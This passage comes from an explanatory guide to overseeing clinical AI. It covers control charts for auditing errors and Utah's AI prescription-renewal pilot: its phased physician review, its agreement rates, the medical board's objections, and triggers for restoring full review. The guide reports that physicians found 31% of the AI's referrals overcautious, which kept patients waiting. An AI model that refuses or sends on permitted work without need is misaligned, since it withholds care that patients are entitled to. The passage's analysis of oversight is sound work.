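At this pace, the clinic would use up its allowance of late reviews on day 17 and complete 91% of reviews on time. To meet the target, it would have to cut late reviews to four a day for the remaining 20 days.

The projection assumes that the next 20 days will resemble the first 10. Suppose a network failure caused 90 of the late reviews in one day and the other nine days produced 30. If the remaining 20 days matched those nine, the month would end with about 187 late reviews, within the allowance. When the alarm goes off, the duty manager should therefore look for the cause before calling in more staff.

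With a single allowance, all 200 late reviews could be of urgent messages, so urgent and routine reviews need separate allowances. Once an allowance has run out, the clinic can no longer meet that month's target, but it still has to review late drafts promptly.

### A control chart for errors

A *control chart* plots a measure over time and marks limits that ordinary chance would rarely cross. Suppose 4% of a clinic's AI outputs usually contain an important error and auditors check 200 random outputs each week:

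- expected errors = 200 × 0.04 = 8
- standard deviation (sigma) = √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.77
- upper limit = 8 + 3 × 2.77 = 16.3.

The chart signals when auditors find 17 or more errors in a week. If nothing has changed, this will happen by chance in about one week in 330, or once every six years. But a clinic that watches 20 such charts, one for each type of output and patient group, can expect about three false alarms a year. After a signal, staff should first check whether the sample was unusual or a new auditor applied a stricter standard.

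Because the chart is set to give few false alarms, it detects increases slowly. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the chart has a 43% chance of signalling in any one week. If the rate rises to 6%, it takes about 10 weeks on average to signal. A *cumulative sum chart* finds small, lasting increases sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week. For example, the clinic could keep a running total that never goes below zero, add the number of errors above 10 each week or subtract the number below 10, and investigate when the total reaches 10. This would detect a rise to 6% in roughly half the time.

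Low error counts deserve attention too. At an error rate of 4%, a weekly audit of 200 outputs should find no errors only about once in 3,500 weeks. If an audit finds none, it is much more likely that the auditors have stopped looking carefully.

Neither chart works for rare, serious harm. If one output in 2,000 could seriously injure a patient, auditors who read 200 a week would find one about every 10 weeks and would need years to notice that the rate had doubled. The clinic should instead investigate every serious case individually, including those that patients and pharmacists report.

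After a model update, the old 4% error rate may no longer apply, so the clinic should temporarily audit more outputs instead of waiting for the weekly chart. If it audits 600 outputs in the first week, the limit is 39 errors, and the chance of detecting a doubled error rate rises from 43% to over 90%. The clinic shouldn't reduce review based on the old model's results until that audit is complete.

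### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried to write this kind of staged reduction into a contract. Doctronic, a health technology company, operates an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. In October 2025, the company signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing, which temporarily waived enforcement of some licensing rules. The service started in January 2026.

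Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, describes the prescription renewal process. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

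The agreement sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 here means pre-release review and phase 2 means retrospective review, both with 100% coverage. In phase 3, most renewals would receive no physician review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase 2, but the signed agreement requires review of every decision.

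Accounts also differ on what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, says patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement specifies patients, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The same page describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the agreement.

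The change could greatly increase pre-release review. The agreement permits drugs from at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reaches phase 2.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The percentages are equivalent to these figures per 1,000 requests:

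| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%) wanted more information |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%) found the referral overcautious |

The physicians therefore agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions. The 65 cases matter most for safety, because the AI would have renewed these prescriptions without information that a physician wanted, such as a laboratory result. The 87 overcautious referrals affect access, since each one makes a patient wait for a physician they may not have needed.

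Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare. When one declined to approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

That 97% makes the AI look better than a symmetrical check would. A second physician read only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second reading could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Suppose the second physician had read every case and, like the first, approved 91%. If 97% of renewals were approved by at least one physician, only 85% would have been approved by both (91% + 91% − 97%).

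Agreement also doesn't measure the catch rate. The physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss what it missed. Doctronic's list includes both lisinopril and ibuprofen, the drugs in the patient message example. If a patient doesn't mention kidney disease and it isn't in the prescription record, the AI and the physician can agree on a dangerous renewal. The reviewers in Nigeria who worked from notes had a similar problem.

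The state's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. The slides also announce an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. In March, the JAMA Health Forum commentary had found no plans for independent evaluation. Both checks are important because, until their results are available, the 91% is Doctronic's assessment of its own product.

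The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office considered the risk to typical users limited. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

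### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

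The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal. It concludes that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. That conclusion depends on physicians catching the AI's errors, and a review of every renewal doesn't show that they do. The reply also defers the board's main objection, which was that the programme was designed to remove that review.

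The American College of Physicians (2026) raised the same issue in a June letter to the board, which argues that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use without a physician's prior approval. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare an AI renewal with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without a patient's full record, and that Utah pharmacists may issue emergency refills from pharmacy records. It also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without an AI renewal, these patients may run out of medication.

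The memo acknowledges that a full record is most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. But it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This reasoning seems inconsistent with the rest of the memo, which says kidney tests are relevant for metformin, a drug on the list. The memo also proposes requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone and regular physician visits for patients on several blood thinners.

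In response to the objections, the state formed a working group with the board and removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The memo also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice.

### The position in late 2026

Doctronic was still in phase 1 in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). The agreement's 12-month term was due to end that month. Under the state's rules, continuing the pilot requires a new decision.

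Utah has expanded the approach. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools, and approved three more company pilots. One of the companies, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels to patients who may never have had them before.

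The later contracts have stricter conditions for reducing review. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Before it can advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed *hard stops*, the cases its AI must refer to a physician (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Doctronic's original contract lists agreement rates among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be too low under either of the newer contracts, if all three companies calculate agreement the same way.

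Legion's time limit for urgent cases is less strict. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days if a business day has eight hours. The limit applies only until the case enters the queue, so it doesn't cover the patient's wait for a clinician to read it. The patients Legion's AI must refer include those with signs of suicidal thoughts.

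### Whether 250 reviews can justify less review

Even if physicians found no harmful renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three. A mistake that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 cases, and a 29% chance of not appearing in 1,250.

The original rule also spread 250 patients across about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Counting each medication group separately is a clear improvement, but most of a group's 250 prescriptions could still be for its safest drug. For example, the agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

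An agreement rate can be a weak test even with a high pass mark. If 99% of renewal requests are suitable, a system that approves every request would agree with a perfect physician 99% of the time while missing every unsuitable one. Nolla's rule against missed hard stops addresses this directly, but the number of such cases may be small. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. If 10 of them have a hard stop and the AI refers all 10, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 26%.

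Some renewals could reasonably move to retrospective review. The patient is usually already taking the drug, so a wrong renewal often continues an existing risk that builds slowly, and a physician who checks it the next day may still have time to correct it. For a stable patient on an allergy tablet, 250 good results within the group could be enough if an independent reviewer has checked a sample against fuller records. They aren't enough for blood thinners, because the first sign of a mistake may be a dangerous bleed.

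Retrospective review also needs a time limit. In its reply to the board, the state said phase 2 review should take place "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement does not specify how many hours or days.

The move from phase 2 to phase 3 is a bigger step because physicians no longer review every renewal. If Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, 10 of them are wrong, and physicians check a random 5%, there is a 60% chance that they check none of the 10. Like the 10% rescreening of cervical smears, a sample this small can't protect most individual patients.

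### When to return to full review

A clinic should decide what would restore full review before it reduces it, while nobody yet depends on the savings. Reasonable triggers include:

- serious harm that a wrong AI output may have caused
- a case that the AI should have referred to a clinician but didn't
- a control chart signal that a check of the audit doesn't explain
- a change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or the permitted drugs, until a new audit is complete
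- a low catch rate, or a log too incomplete for the clinic to trust its other figures.

Utah has adopted part of this for its newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, including Nolla's. According to the state's FAQ page, after a severe adverse event or critical system failure, companies must report it within 24 hours, pause autonomous operation and return to 100% physician review. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic trigger, although the office can end the pilot at any time.

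Changes that seem helpful need the same caution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious referrals. This would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the system might also approve more renewals that a physician would question. The results from the first five months would no longer apply to the retuned system. The state's office has said it isn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution.

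Returning to full review also requires more physician time. If physicians sample 10% of 3,000 monthly renewals and spend five minutes on each, they need 25 hours a month, whereas full review takes 250. A service that can't get those extra hours has to pause AI renewals instead and find another way to supply patients who are about to run out of medication.

### Other approaches to monitoring

In 2025 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) said the NHS could use DERM, software that assesses images of skin lesions in patients with suspected skin cancer, for three years. This was on condition that further evidence was collected during that time, including on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin. Utah's agreements also expire, but they tie each reduction in review mainly to a number of cases and physicians' agreement with the AI. A biopsy can show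 whether DERM was right, but prescription renewals rarely produce such a clear answer, which is a reason to ask for more evidence before reducing review.

US hospitals have guidance on monitoring but few detailed requirements. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance in 2025 that calls for continuing quality checks and confidential reporting of safety events. The University of California, San Francisco designed its IMPACC platform to monitor deployed clinical AI tools continuously, so that staff don't have to rely on occasional audits.

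In January 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the veterans' health system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, although clinicians could use AI chat tools in patient care. In a hospital without such a mechanism, a lack of reported incidents is not reassuring, because staff may have seen errors and had nowhere to report them.
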